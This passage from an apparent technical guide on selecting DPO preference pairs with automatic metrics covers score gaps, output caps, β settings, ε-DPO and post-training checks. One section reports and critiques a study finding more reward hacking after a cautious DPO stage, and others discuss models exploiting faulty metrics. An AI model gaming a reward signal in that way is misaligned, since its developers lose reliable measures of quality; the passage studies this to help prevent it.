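and averages the rows of this simplified table. The idea is that genuine agreement among the samples produces a few large patterns and erratic scores produce many small ones.

The gains were small. Selecting by BLEURT from 256 translations by a 418-million-parameter model raised BLEURT from 53.8 to 61.1 and lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 21.8. Keeping only the largest pattern raised BLEU to 22.3 and lowered BLEURT to 60.1. Keeping two patterns gave smaller but broader gains in the metrics not used for selection. The method did not help when selecting by BLEU, and its results with chrF were unstable.

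SVD also can't remove a consistent bias. If BLEURT overrates a candidate against every reference, the error fills a whole row of the table. This is also a simple pattern, so SVD would probably keep it if the bias is large.

Both studies select outputs from a fixed model, so they provide only indirect evidence about training. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that DPO might suffer less from metric bias because it doesn't use the evaluation metric directly, though they expect that similar problems could occur. Their reasoning is weaker when the pairs are built with a metric, because the labels then carry the metric's bias. A developer could still use averaged ranks with any of the selection rules.

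### Gaps, requirements and caps

After scoring, the developer can reject some of the pairs. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, give an unusually complete set of rules for this. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to answer questions about images. For each question, stronger models wrote a checklist of essential and additional criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A judge then scored each of 32 candidates 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion three times, and the median was used.

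A pair had to satisfy these rules:

1. The winner gets full marks on every essential criterion, except that one may be only half met. It must not repeat itself endlessly or mix languages.
2. The loser fails at least one essential criterion or only half meets at least two.
3. The winner's weighted total exceeds the loser's by at least 5 points.
4. Of the pairs that remain, the four with the widest gaps enter the training set.
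5. No output appears in more than two pairs.

They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured the average score on their own benchmark:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| All five rules | 61.01 |
| No requirements on essential criteria | 58.36 |
| No cap on how often an output appears | 59.34 |
| Random pairs that meet the minimum gap | 60.76 |
| Narrowest gaps that meet the minimum | 59.96 |

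The requirements on essential criteria mattered most. They work like the hard gate that Cieślak and Łubiński compared with a summed score, since a candidate can't make up for a wrong answer with many minor merits. Choosing pairs with the widest gaps beat choosing them at random by only a quarter of a point, so extreme selection seems to add little once pairs meet the other conditions. Yu and colleagues report one result per version on a private benchmark, so small differences could be chance.

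The cap is useful when the metric has a fault. Without it, an output with a wrongly high score could win all four pairs for a prompt. The cap limits each output to two of the four, so at least two different outputs must win, although some of the other winners have lower scores.

A minimum score gap protects against noise but not against faulty outputs that the metric heavily overrates. Pairs in which these outputs are preferred tend to have the widest gaps, so raising the minimum removes sound pairs first and increases the share of faulty ones. Both a minimum gap and a hard requirement also leave some prompts without any pair, often the easiest and hardest.

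In a separate experiment, the same model averaged 81.1 on three public tests before training, 75.8 after training on pairs chosen by outcome alone, and 82.7 with the checklist rules. Checking only the final answer was not enough, although it had worked well for Pang and colleagues on school mathematics.

### β, early stopping and fresh samples

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a fixed limit on divergence from the reference model as the consensus method for reducing over-optimisation. In DPO, the main control is β. Yang and colleagues' test with BLEURT showed that a high β lowers the risk but also loses some of the improvement. Yu and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.5, higher than the values common in chat experiments.

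Early stopping takes little extra work if the developer saves the model several times during training and scores each copy with a held-out metric. The first copy should be saved early, because Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained models often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. Neither the training loss nor a fall in the winners' probability is a good guide to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as that probability fell and got worse only later. If the developer uses a held-out metric to choose which copy to keep, the final evaluation needs yet another measure.

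Keeping the model close to the reference model doesn't stop it from learning a simple bias. In the same study, output length explained more of the log-ratios in models with tighter limits on divergence. A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation either, and may have made it worse. Under tight limits, a model trained with the penalty did worse than one trained with the standard loss.

Fresh samples helped Pang and colleagues more than extra old pairs did, but required another round of sampling and scoring. Because further rounds with the same metric can amplify its faults, the developer should read a new set of winners in each round. Yu and colleagues report a score of 61.01 for training in three stages and 59.27 for training in one. They split an existing set of pairs across the three stages and updated the reference model between stages, so the difference isn't clear evidence for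 fresh samples.

### A separate β for each pair

DPO normally uses one β for every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair by checking whether a model trained with a slightly different β would separate the winner from the loser more clearly.

Training extra models to find out would be expensive, so they estimate the answer from the two models that DPO already runs. Let f_θ be the current model's logits for the next token, and f_ref those of the reference model. The estimates for a lower β and a higher β are

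$$
f_{\beta^-}=(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta-\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}},\qquad
f_{\beta^+}=(1-\varepsilon)f_\theta+\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}},
$$

where β⁻ = β/(1 + ε), β⁺ = β/(1 − ε), and ε is a small number. If the log-probability gap between winner and loser is widest at β⁻ and narrowest at β⁺, the pair gets β⁻. If the order is reversed, it gets β⁺. Otherwise β stays the same. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

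For example, suppose that answers are single tokens, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1, and the reference model gives the winner and loser of each pair equal probability. If training has put the winner ahead by 0.2 in log-probability, the estimated gap is 0.22 at the lower β and 0.18 at the higher one, so the pair gets β = 0.091. If the winner has instead fallen behind by 0.2, the estimates are −0.22 and −0.18, and the pair gets β = 0.111. The method therefore relaxes the limit on pairs where the model is learning to prefer the winner and tightens it on pairs where the model is learning to prefer the loser.

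On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rates were 35.6% with ε-DPO and 26.8% with ordinary DPO. Lee and colleagues also tested ε-DPO on dialogue, where it achieved better win rates at the same KL divergence than a method that updates the reference model during training. Automatic judges decided all these win rates. ε-DPO needs no extra passes through the policy or reference model. A larger ε makes the KL divergence grow faster.

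It is less clear that ε-DPO would help with a faulty metric. Its rule for adjusting β depends on how well the model separates the two outputs, not on whether the label is right. A fault that appears in many winners is easy to learn, so pairs with that fault would tend to get a lower β. A higher β also strengthens the gradient for confusing pairs, which probably include many that the metric ordered wrongly.

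### Can a high β backfire?

Some developers follow DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores new outputs as the model writes them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious DPO stage led to more reward hacking in this second stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then continued training each version on school mathematics against three small reward models. They measured reward hacking by how much more the reward had risen from its starting value than actual accuracy had, summed over the run.

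| β in the DPO stage | Cumulative reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The evidence is weak. Three runs would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the online stage also increased with β, so the three versions differed in more than their first stage.

The measure may be unreliable. The gap between reward and accuracy was mostly negative, and in the low-β run it fell to about minus three million, probably because it was divided by a starting value near zero. The total ignores all negative gaps, so it leaves out most of what happened in that run.

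Two findings also weaken Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, which is that a high β reduces the variety of the model's outputs and so makes the reward models easier to exploit. Entropy was almost the same in all three models after DPO, and the proof in the appendix shows that the ideal model's entropy rises with β or stays the same. The study is a reason to retest a cautious DPO model after online training, but not a good reason to lower β.

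### Checks after training

The held-out metric should come from a different family than the metric used to build the pairs. In Kovacs and colleagues' results, translations picked by MetricX improved on XCOMET-XXL, but human raters saw no improvement. BLEURT scores matched the raters' judgements of which of the five sets of picks were worse than the default. chrF fell for all five, including the COMET22 picks, which the raters found about as good as the default. A fall in an overlap metric such as chrF is therefore a reason to look at the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they got worse.

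A blind human comparison is the best check on overall quality. Raters should see unlabelled outputs from the old and new models in random order, on prompts not used in training. If the true preference rate for the new model is 60%, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result; at 55%, the same chance requires about 780. Rating the 400 outputs in the smaller test would take one person about four hours at the pace of Agrawal and colleagues' linguists. The comparison could still miss a rare fault, so someone should also read the outputs that the original metric scores highest.

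Neither check would reveal a model that gives everyone the same good answer. To detect this, the developer can sample perhaps 16 outputs per prompt before and after training and check whether the average distance in meaning between outputs for the same prompt has shrunk. Measuring this distance among acceptable outputs alone, as Karouzos and colleagues did, helps to show whether variety fell because the model lost acceptable alternatives or because it made fewer errors. If variety has fallen too far, the developer can select the pairs again with a rule such as DivPO.

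### Choosing a rule for the five outputs

The right selection rule depends mainly on how the metric errs. The five outputs scored 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.39 can illustrate two kinds of error. If the metric is noisy, half the variance in these scores might be random error. If it is exploitable, the output scored 0.81 might cite an invented source.

| Rule | Exact metric | Noisy metric: chance that the order is right | Exploitable metric |
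|---|---|---|---|
| Best selection, random loser | Order always right | 77% on average | Fault wins |
| Mean selection, 0.66 as loser | Order always right | 77% | Fault wins |
| Extreme selection, 0.39 as loser | Order always right | 98% | Fault wins |

When the metric is exact, such as the measured speed of a program that has passed all its tests, every pair has the right label, so the developer can choose the pair the model will learn most from. Extreme selection is a sensible default for a pool of five, since it worked well for Xiao and colleagues at that size. If the 0.39 output is too strange to be a useful comparison, the 0.66 output is a better loser. When several good answers are worth keeping, a median split makes both the 0.81 and 0.74 outputs winners.

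Extreme selection has a stronger case when the metric is noisy, because it is much less likely to label a pair wrongly. If the metric is a judge whose scores vary each time it reads an output, averaging several scores per output is an alternative. Suppose the judge scores each output four times and the averages are the same five numbers. The chance that the output scoring 0.81 really is better than the one scoring 0.66 rises from 77% to 97%, and mean selection becomes nearly as safe as extreme selection.

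None of the three selection rules is safe when the metric can be exploited, because all of them make the faulty output the winner. If a program can detect invented sources, the developer should remove the faulty output before selecting pairs. Extreme selection then pairs the output that scored 0.74 with the one that scored 0.39.

If no program can detect the fault, a metric from another family may help. Suppose a second metric ranks the five outputs fifth, first, third, second and fourth, in the order listed above. Their average ranks are then 3, 1.5, 3, 3 and 4.5, so the output scoring 0.74 is chosen and the one scoring 0.39 is again rejected. Without a second metric, a median split limits the fault's effect, since the faulty output is preferred in only two of the four pairs.
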